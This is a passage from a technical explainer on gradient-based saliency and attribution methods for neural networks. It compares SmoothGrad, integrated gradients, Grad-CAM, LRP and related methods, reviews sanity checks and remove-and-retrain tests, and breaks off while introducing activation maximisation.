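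How much averaging reduces the noise depends on how quickly the score varies. Differentiation multiplies the height of a ripple with frequency ω by ω, and averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−σ²ω²/2). In the previous section, a ripple with ω = 1,000 made a slope swing between −10 and 10. Averaging with σ = 0.005 reduces that range to about ±0.00004. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves general versions of both effects and concludes that SmoothGrad and its relatives are band-pass filters whose band depends on the amount of noise. Two maps made with different σ can therefore differ because they show different parts of the same function. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that this kind of smoothing makes an explanation clearer but may move it away from the original model.

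The noisy copies introduce error of their own. When σ is 0.15, a pixel with a value of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 exceeds 1 in 37% of copies, and such values never occur in the training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples, puts their share at up to 12.6%, and adapts the sampling to avoid them. Copies that stay within the scale can also be unlike anything in the training data.

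Two variants of SmoothGrad suggest that the fluctuations may be informative. SquareGrad averages the squared gradients over the noisy copies, and VarGrad computes the variance of the gradients, which measures the fluctuations that SmoothGrad removes. In Muzellec and colleagues' comparison on ResNet50, both outperformed SmoothGrad, with faithfulness scores of 0.36 against 0.23. The size of the fluctuations seems to indicate where the object is, though their direction may be uninformative.

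### Integrated gradients

SmoothGrad looks only a short distance from the image, so it cannot escape a wide plateau. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* deals with plateaus by choosing a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image x. The attribution of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

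where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The attributions sum to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

In the small network, take the baseline (0, 0), where the score is 0, and the input (2, 0.5), where it is 7.5. The points on the line are (2α, 0.5α). The unit h₁ is on along the whole line, and h₂ switches on when 2.5α exceeds 1, at α = 0.4. The gradient is therefore (2, −2) for the first 40% of the line and (5, 1) for the remaining 60%. Its average is

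- for x₁: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8
- for x₂: 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2

Multiplying by the inputs gives attributions of 7.6 and −0.1, which add up to 7.5. Gradient times input gave 10 and 0.5, a total that was 3 too high. The sign for x₂ has also changed, because a small increase in x₂ raises the score near (2, 0.5), but over the whole line from the baseline, x₂ slightly lowers it.

In practice, a sum over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral. With m = 1, the sum is the gradient at the image times the difference from the baseline. With m = 4, the small network's attributions are 8.5 and 0.125, and their total of 8.625 is 15% too high. The paper recommends checking the total and increasing m until the total is right. Usually 20 to 300 points were enough to bring it within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

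Choosing the baseline is harder. With a baseline of (0, 0.5), where the small network also scores 0, x₁ gets the whole 7.5 and x₂ gets nothing, because x₂ does not change along the line. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even when those pixels show a ball that the network has recognised. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also suggests random noise as a baseline for images, but notes that black may give cleaner edges, which is a reason based on the map's appearance. It seems safer to compute maps from at least two baselines and trust only the attributions that are similar across them.

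The paper also argues that its method, integrated gradients, is the natural one. It requires, among other things, that an input get a non-zero attribution if changing it alone changes the output, and that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. The raw gradient fails the first requirement where the output is flat, as do deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients meets both requirements and is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Sarpong and Commey note that other sets of axioms lead to the same formula, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore do not justify choosing a straight line through images that may not resemble any in the training data.

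Integrated gradients also reduces noise less than its maps suggest. Multiplying by the pixel values makes the map resemble the photograph, and Smilkov and colleagues caution that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none. Muzellec and colleagues tested stability by measuring how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Integrated gradients scored 0.72 and the plain saliency map 0.67, where a lower score means a more stable map.

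It works best when the amounts of attribution matter. Applied to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, it gave identical attributions to atoms of the same type that were bonded to different neighbours. The architecture turned out not to fully combine the features of atoms with those of their bonds, so the network could not distinguish these atoms.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues avoid most of the noise by not carrying the gradient all the way to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, whose channels tend to respond to parts of objects and still record where they are. Let Aᵏ be the activations of channel k at each position. The weight of the channel is the average over positions of the derivative of the class's logit with respect to Aᵏ:

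αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

where Z is the number of positions. The map is then

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The final ReLU removes regions that are evidence against the class. For VGG-16 the map has 14 × 14 cells, each covering a block of about 16 × 16 pixels in the photograph, and interpolation enlarges it to full size. The method requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and the only choice to make is which layer to use.

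Because the gradient never passes through the lower layers, their strides, pooling and ReLUs can't add noise to it. The map is therefore smooth because of how Grad-CAM builds it, and its smoothness isn't evidence about whether the network ignores fine detail. Averaging over positions can also hide an effect. If a channel's derivatives at four positions are 2, −2, 0 and 0, its weight is 0 and it drops out of the map, even if it is active only at the first position, where raising the activation by 1 would raise the logit by 2. In networks such as ResNet50, which average each channel over the image and then apply one linear layer, a channel's derivative is the same at every position, so averaging the derivatives loses no information.

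On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for Simonyan-style maps, and it needed only a threshold at 15% of the map's maximum, with no colour segmentation. It also separates classes much better than guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps to make "Guided Grad-CAM", which combines fine detail with the right location. Workers identified the category from these maps 61% of the time, compared with 44% for guided backpropagation alone. The fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation, so it has the faults described above.

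A coarse map can reveal bias in the training data. In one case study from the Grad-CAM paper, a network learned to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses to the training set raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 82% to 90%. This improvement is evidence, independent of the maps, that the network had been relying on gender.

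Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, yet Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still located the animals. They present this as robustness, but it can also be read as a limitation. The maps stayed much the same although the network's decision had changed completely. A Grad-CAM map for a class therefore shows where the network finds evidence for that class, and it can look convincing even when that evidence has no influence on the outcome.

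### Filtering out high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues regard the gradient's high frequencies as artefacts and remove them directly. Their method, FORGrad, takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, sets everything above a cut-off frequency to zero and transforms back. The attribution method then uses this filtered gradient in place of the original. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and method by trying a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet images and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness score.

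That score combines how fast the class probability falls as pixels are deleted from the image in order of attribution with how fast it rises as they are inserted into an empty image in the same order. For gradient times input on ResNet50, the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unchanged, so only broad patches remain. At 5 the map became too diffuse to be useful. Filtering the gradient worked better than filtering the finished map, probably because many maps contain absolute values. Filtering cancels neighbouring derivatives of 1 and −1, but not if their absolute values are taken first.

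The table gives Muzellec and colleagues' results for ResNet50 on a separate set of 1,280 images. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the score, does not use gradients.

| Method | Seconds per 100 images | Faithfulness | Faithfulness with filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
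| Integrated gradients | 42.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 46.6 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 41.5 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.24 | 0.31 | – |
| RISE | 626 | 0.41 | – |

With filtering, the saliency map scores higher than unfiltered SmoothGrad and takes about a fiftieth of the computation. The gains are less conclusive than they look because the cut-off was tuned to the same score that the table reports, though on different images. The score may also favour smooth maps regardless of their accuracy. Deleting a solid patch can destroy an object more thoroughly than deleting the same number of scattered pixels, because the scattered pixels' neighbours still carry some of the missing information. A second measure covers random sets of pixels and compares the drop in the network's score with the pixels' total attribution. Filtering made almost no difference on this measure (0.39 against 0.40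 for the saliency map), though Muzellec and colleagues consider the measure biased towards high frequencies.

SmoothGrad averages out variation between the gradients of nearby images, so it can leave a fine pattern in place if every noisy copy shares it, such as a checkerboard caused by strides. The filter removes fine patterns within a single gradient, whether or not the noisy copies share them, which may explain why combining the two raised SmoothGrad's score so much. But if a network relies on fine texture to recognise a class, a filtered map will hide that texture.

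### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends on what the map is for. The raw gradient, with its sign kept, is the right choice for predicting how the score would respond to a small change in the pixels. The other methods serve different purposes.

Grad-CAM shows roughly which parts of an image a convolutional network uses as evidence for a class. It takes little compute and distinguishes between classes well. Integrated gradients is the better choice for dividing a score among the inputs, provided that the attributions sum to the difference in score between the input and the baseline, and that the baseline appears alongside the map. SmoothGrad suits cases that need pixel-level detail, and its σ and n belong in the caption. A filtered saliency map is a reasonable substitute when 50 backward passes are too many. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet are hard to recommend for explaining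 a classification, since they drop negative paths and their maps barely change with the chosen class.

Showing the unprocessed gradient next to the result of any method helps readers see how much of the picture the processing contributed. The ranking of methods may change with the data. Samek and colleagues replaced the most salient regions of images with random pixels and measured how far the score fell. For a network trained to recognise places, replacing regions chosen by the gradient lowered the score less than replacing randomly chosen regions on one set of photographs, but initially lowered it more on another.

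### Transformers and language models

These recommendations come mostly from convolutional networks and carry over only partly to other architectures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, seven of them transformers or hybrids, and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for the others. To use Grad-CAM on a transformer, they arranged the vectors for the image patches in a grid and treated them as channels. When tested on whether the map's peak fell inside a box around the object, Grad-CAM scored well on most transformers but poorly on those with linear attention, a cheaper form of attention. A stricter test against the object's exact outline showed that much of the apparent success came from boxes being easy to hit.

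Some researchers use the attention weights instead of the gradient. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace how much each patch contributes to the final layer. Nishankar and colleagues found that its maps were stable but located objects poorly. The method also requires a single attention matrix over the whole image, which only one of their seven transformer models had.

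In language models the inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token cannot change by a small amount, so researchers differentiate with respect to its embedding, the vector that represents it in the network. The dot product of this gradient and the embedding gives one number per token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) both use this method, called gradient times input, as a baseline for newer methods. Integrated gradients also remains common, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that applied researchers often run it through Captum, a software library.

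Choosing a baseline is again difficult. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommended an embedding of all zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a model trained to predict the next token has not learned to treat zeros as missing information. The model in that paper learned to fill in masked tokens, so its [MASK] embedding represents missing information. The paper uses this embedding as the baseline, but most language models have no equivalent.

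Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no baseline and takes only one backward pass. It starts with the score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the inputs. In the rule that Samek and colleagues give, unit i receives from unit j the share

Rᵢ = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

where a stands for activations, w for weights and R for the amount to be divided. A small constant in the denominator keeps it away from zero. In the small network at (2, 0.5), h₁ contributes 3 and h₂ contributes 4.5. Dividing the 3 in the ratio 2 to −0.5 gives 4 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, and dividing the 4.5 in the ratio 2 to 0.5 gives them 3.6 and 0.9. The totals are 7.6 and −0.1, the same as for integrated gradients. In deeper networks the two generally differ, and LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

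AttnLRP extends these rules to attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes AttnLRP as the input times a gradient computed with small changes to the backward pass. Like guided backpropagation, AttnLRP therefore replaces the true derivative with a modified one, but its rules aim to preserve the total and keep negative contributions.

Some evidence suggests that the modification helps. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model produced a wrong token, and masked the input tokens with the highest attributions until the model's top prediction changed. The prediction changed in every case with both AttnLRP and an older version of LRP, but not in every case with the plain gradient. The best rules vary between models, though. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested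 sets of rules on transformers trained on gene activity and chose the most faithful set for each architecture. It selected AttnLRP's rule for a model based on Pythia but not for one based on Gemma 2.

Researchers now also apply these formulas to activations inside a network. Attribution patching, which Cirillo and colleagues describe, estimates how the output would change if an internal activation took the value it has on a different input. It multiplies the difference between the two values by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input, with the value from the different input as the baseline. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass to produce estimates for all components, whereas actually replacing the activations takes one forward pass per component.

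Like a saliency map, the estimate fails when the output does not change in proportion to the activation. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP with a method that uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of the components a language model needs for a task. The learned ranking was better than all three at finding small sets of components that preserve the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single training step, their method is on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, so the advantage comes from further training, which repeatedly tests the ranking against the model's actual output.

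## Testing whether a saliency map reflects the network

A saliency map can highlight the right object and still have little to do with what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. People expect a classifier to use an object's outline, so they can easily mistake a map of edges for an explanation.

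Convolution can produce such edges without any learning. For example, a row of pixels might be dark (0.2) on the left and bright (0.8) on the right. A network applies one filter, with weights 2, 1 and −2 for a pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself and its right neighbour, then a ReLU, and sums the outputs. Away from the edge, every unit is on, and the derivative of the sum with respect to each pixel is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. At the edge, two units switch off, and the derivatives for the four nearest pixels become −1, −2, 2 and 3. The gradient marks the edge even though the weights are arbitrary. Adebayo and colleagues derive this effect for a single layer of 3 × 3 filters and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

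Methods that multiply the gradient by the image add the image's edges to the saliency map a second time. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the images still dominated the results.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues' first test replaces the network's weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. They computed maps for a trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, then randomised its layers from the top down in 17 stages, recomputing the maps at each stage. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They compared the maps by rank correlation, with and without absolute values, and by SSIM, a measure of visual similarity.

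The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from a random network's. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The bird in a test photograph remained visible in their maps after several stages, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

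The second test shuffles the labels of the training images. A network can then fit the training set only by memorising it, and does no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to over 95% accuracy on shuffled labels, using handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation map changed too, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

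*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test with eight methods and found that every one that leaves backpropagation unmodified is sensitive to the weights.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Whether a method passes the test depends partly on how the maps are compared. In the small network from the first section, suppose we replace the output weights 2 and 3 with random numbers v₁ and v₂. At (0.4, 0.1) only h₁ is on, so the gradient is (v₁, −v₁). Its two entries always have the same absolute value, so a map of absolute values, scaled for display, never changes, while a signed map flips whenever v₁ is negative. Sundararajan and Taly showed in *A Note about* (2018) that integrated gradients passes the test when the signs are kept, a result that Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based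 Sanity Checks* (2022).

The example also shows that a correct map can survive randomisation. The lower weights make the two inputs equally important at (0.4, 0.1), whatever the top weights are. More generally, Binder and colleagues argue that if the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the pixel blank before and after randomisation. When they randomised all but the first 12 layers of VGG-16, many structures in the LRP maps survived. Skip connections preserve even more. In a 34-layer residual network, the logits before and after randomising single layers were clearly correlated, so the maps should also have stayed similar.

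Another problem is that noise passes. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random numbers have a covariance of zero and score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Adebayo and colleagues measured about 0.0002 for pairs of random maps when they calibrated the test. The raw gradient may therefore pass partly because it is noisy. When Binder and colleagues instead replaced patches of the image with blurred copies and recorded the network's output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients.

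Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network may look much like a random network's map. To avoid this, they paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair by the photograph that came from a chosen group of five classes. They then fine-tuned a network on the pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. They judged the maps by eye, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that guided backpropagation is at least somewhat sensitive to training.

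None of these critics dispute that a map should depend on the weights. Their objections suggest a better version of the test, which randomises all the layers, keeps the signs and uses images where the object and the evidence for the class are in different places. It also needs a control for noise, such as changing the image imperceptibly and recomputing the map with the trained weights. If this alters the map as much as randomising the weights does, the test shows very little.

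Researchers still use the original version of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a transformer, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because a map of random numbers would also have changed.

### Guided backpropagation as partial image recovery

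Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation produces such clear pictures. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. If the vector y is one patch of the image, a filter w is on when w · y is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are on and have positive output weights.

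Random filters point in all directions, but the filters that are on all have a positive component along y. If y is (1, 0), their first coordinates are all positive, while their second coordinates average zero. Adding many of them therefore gives a vector that points along y. This is why guided backpropagation approximately reproduces each patch, and so the whole image, whichever class it starts from. The plain gradient also adds up the filters that are on, but it first multiplies them by positive and negative output weights that average zero, so the patch cancels out and only noise remains.

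The recovery works only if there are enough filters to average over, and the number needed grows with filter size. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Fully connected layers need far more units because each unit covers the whole image. In one experiment, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

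Trained filters no longer point in all directions. Some patches, such as those without edges, activate few or no filters, so they disappear from the picture. Training influences which patches appear, but according to Nie and colleagues, the choice of class has almost no effect. Their theoretical argument for this is weak because it relies on the weights into two units of VGG-16 having similar histograms, and two units can have the same histogram even if their weights are arranged quite differently.

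The experiments are more convincing. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained weights up to the last group of convolutional layers and randomised everything above, the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet.

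In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map did not. This is weaker evidence, because Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient also fluctuates between nearly identical images that the network classifies the same way.

The theory is also consistent with Yona and Greenfeld's result. Fine-tuning on the pairs could have changed which patches appear. Guided backpropagation would then reflect something the network learned without showing why the network scores one class above another.

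### Removing pixels and retraining

A map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong pixels. One check is to remove the highlighted pixels and see how far the network's accuracy falls, but accuracy can also fall because images with missing pixels are unlike anything the network saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, which reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than the loss of information.

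Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector.

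A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 were informative, and ranked the informative ones last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it fell only after they had removed the 12 uninformative features.

They then tested 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet and on photographs of birds and food. Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation hurt accuracy less than removing random ones, and SmoothGrad was no better. SquareGrad and VarGrad did far better than random.

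One objection is that the new networks may not use the same pixels as the original. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only the first, removing that pixel doesn't make a new network less accurate, because it can learn to use the second. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and measure accuracy at several levels of removal, so that a sharp fall can show when the last copy of some information has been removed.

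Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map covers exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, filling them with grey leaves a grey 7, which a new network can learn to recognise, so an accurate map could get a poor score. Their alternative, ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which hides the shape. It needs no retraining and cuts the computation by up to 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this filling method works only for images.

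The most serious problem may be that both tests favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a 2026 workshop, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds. Neither choice depends on a network, but the accuracy after retraining was very different:

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
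|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

They then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had also found that smoothing its own method's maps improved their ROAR results.

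This makes the success of SquareGrad and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the removed regions may explain part of the two methods' advantage.

Srinivas and Fleuret removed the pixels that a gradient ranked as least important and measured how well a standard network still classified the images. Gradients from two other networks, trained with penalties on the gradient, identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. This is another reason for caution, because the test must partly measure which pixels matter for the task, regardless of which network is being explained.

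### Different maps for the same classifier

A classifier's probabilities do not determine its logit gradients. As the first section explained, adding the same function to every logit can change these gradients at will without changing any probability. In the small network at (2, 0.5), with a rival whose logit is always 0.3, adding −5x₁ to both logits has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
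| Logit S | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Rival's logit | 0.3 | −9.7 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.9993 | 0.9993 |
| Gradient of S | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients of S | (7.6, −0.1) | (−2.4, −0.1) |
| Gradient of S minus the rival's logit | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Gradient of the loss | (−0.0037, −0.0007) | (−0.0037, −0.0007) |

After the change, the gradient of S suggests that x₁ has no effect, but the network's decisions depend on x₁ exactly as before. Integrated gradients has the same problem, even though its attributions still sum to the correct total, −2.5.

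*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, and heatmaps computed from those probabilities do not change, but heatmaps computed from its logits highlight the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class.

The gradients of the loss, of a probability and of the difference between two logits all avoid this problem. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using the gradient of the probability, and reports that the logarithm of the probability gives much the same maps. The probability and the loss both have tiny gradients when the network is confident, so the difference between two logits is usually more practical. It requires choosing a second class to compare against, such as the runner-up, and the map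 then shows what favours one class over the other.

Single logits may still work well on networks that nobody has tampered with. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods and integrated gradients located the relevant region better when applied to logits than to probabilities. But the difference between two logits also takes just one backward pass, so there is little reason to risk relying on a single logit, particularly when auditing someone else's network. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly recommend that pixel-removal tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of changes in a logit.

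A related test from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate, so the output stays the same. The gradient and guided backpropagation pass, but gradient times input fails. If the small network received x₁ − 2 in place of x₁, the input (2, 0.5) would become (0, 0.5), and gradient times input would assign x₁ 0 instead of 10. Integrated gradients fails with a baseline of zeros but passes if the baseline is a black image, because the values that represent black shift along with the input.

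### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

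The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of feature values the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the possible networks include piecewise linear functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and change slope freely outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

The theorem limits how reliably a user can tell, from the attribution alone, whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The user has one worst-case probability of answering correctly for networks where the output rises, and another for networks where it falls. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, and a coin flip already achieves that sum. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature matters at all.

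An example with a single feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. One function is 0.5x, which rises steadily to 1. Another rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0.5 for the first function and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients and the gradient also had opposite signs for x₂ in the small network.

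The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

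The image result is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel. People usually look for regions in a saliency map, and the experiment did not test regions.

The gradient still correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all these methods are correct for a linear model. A complete method also gives the correct total difference from the baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most as much as the input does, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this with five random trials. Testing ten features that change together takes about 20,000 trials for a similar chance, so this approach suits questions about a few features better than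 those about thousands of pixels.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers correlated features, where equally good models can rely on different ones. If one model relies more on feature A and another more on feature B, a ranking that stays the same for both models can't be faithful to both. The paper proves, with a formal check in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in this situation. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a pixel ranking from one network may reveal little about another network trained for the same task.

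### Checks before relying on a map

The cheapest checks come first, and a failure at any step is a reason to change the method or drop the claim.

1. Write down what the map should predict, such as "covering the watermark will lower the probability of this class". If the prediction concerns only one region, cover that region in several ways and measure the effect directly.
2. Compute the map from the difference between the class's logit and a rival's, and keep the signs.
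3. Compare the map with an edge detector's output and with a map for an unrelated class. If all three look alike, the map does not explain the classification.
4. Randomise all the weights and recompute the map. As a control for noise, also recompute it with the trained weights on an imperceptibly altered image.
5. Remove the highlighted pixels and record the change in probability. For comparison, remove an area of the same shape somewhere else in the image, so that a blurry map gains no advantage.
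6. If the claim is about the task and not just this network, repeat the work on several independently trained networks.

For a claim about a component inside the network, the equivalent of step 5 is activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with one recorded on a different input. Cirillo and colleagues ran their sound classifier on a recording of rain but replaced the output of one early module with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner.

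## Synthesising an image that activates a chosen unit

The synthesis procedure outlined in the first section is usually called activation maximisation. It changes an image in steps along the input gradient to increase the activation of a chosen unit or channel, or a class score. Gradient noise does more harm here than in a saliency map because every step adds some of it to the image, and a typical run takes hundreds of steps.

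### Gradient ascent at a fixed norm

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and its name. For a unit with activation a(x), they looked for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The constraint keeps the image from growing without limit.

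A linear unit shows what the constraint does. If a = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The input of norm 1 that maximises the activation points in the same direction, so it is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5. A penalty can replace the constraint. Maximising 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²) gives (3, 4), where the derivatives 3 − x₁ and 4 − x₂ are both zero. Halving the penalty's weight gives (6, 8). All three solutions are the pattern set by the unit's weights, and the constraint or penalty changes only its contrast.

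In a network with hidden units, the input's norm can also change the pattern. The small network from the first section has the score S = 2h₁ + 3h₂. Among inputs of norm 1, S is highest at (0.71, −0.71), where only h₁ is on. Among inputs of norm 2, it is highest at (1.96, 0.39), where both units are on. The two images therefore give opposite impressions of which sign of x₂ raises the score. The result can also depend on where the ascent starts. At norm 1, ascent from (0.6, −0.8) reaches the best input, where S is 2.8, but ascent from (0.8, 0.6) stops at (0.98, 0.20), where S is 2.1.

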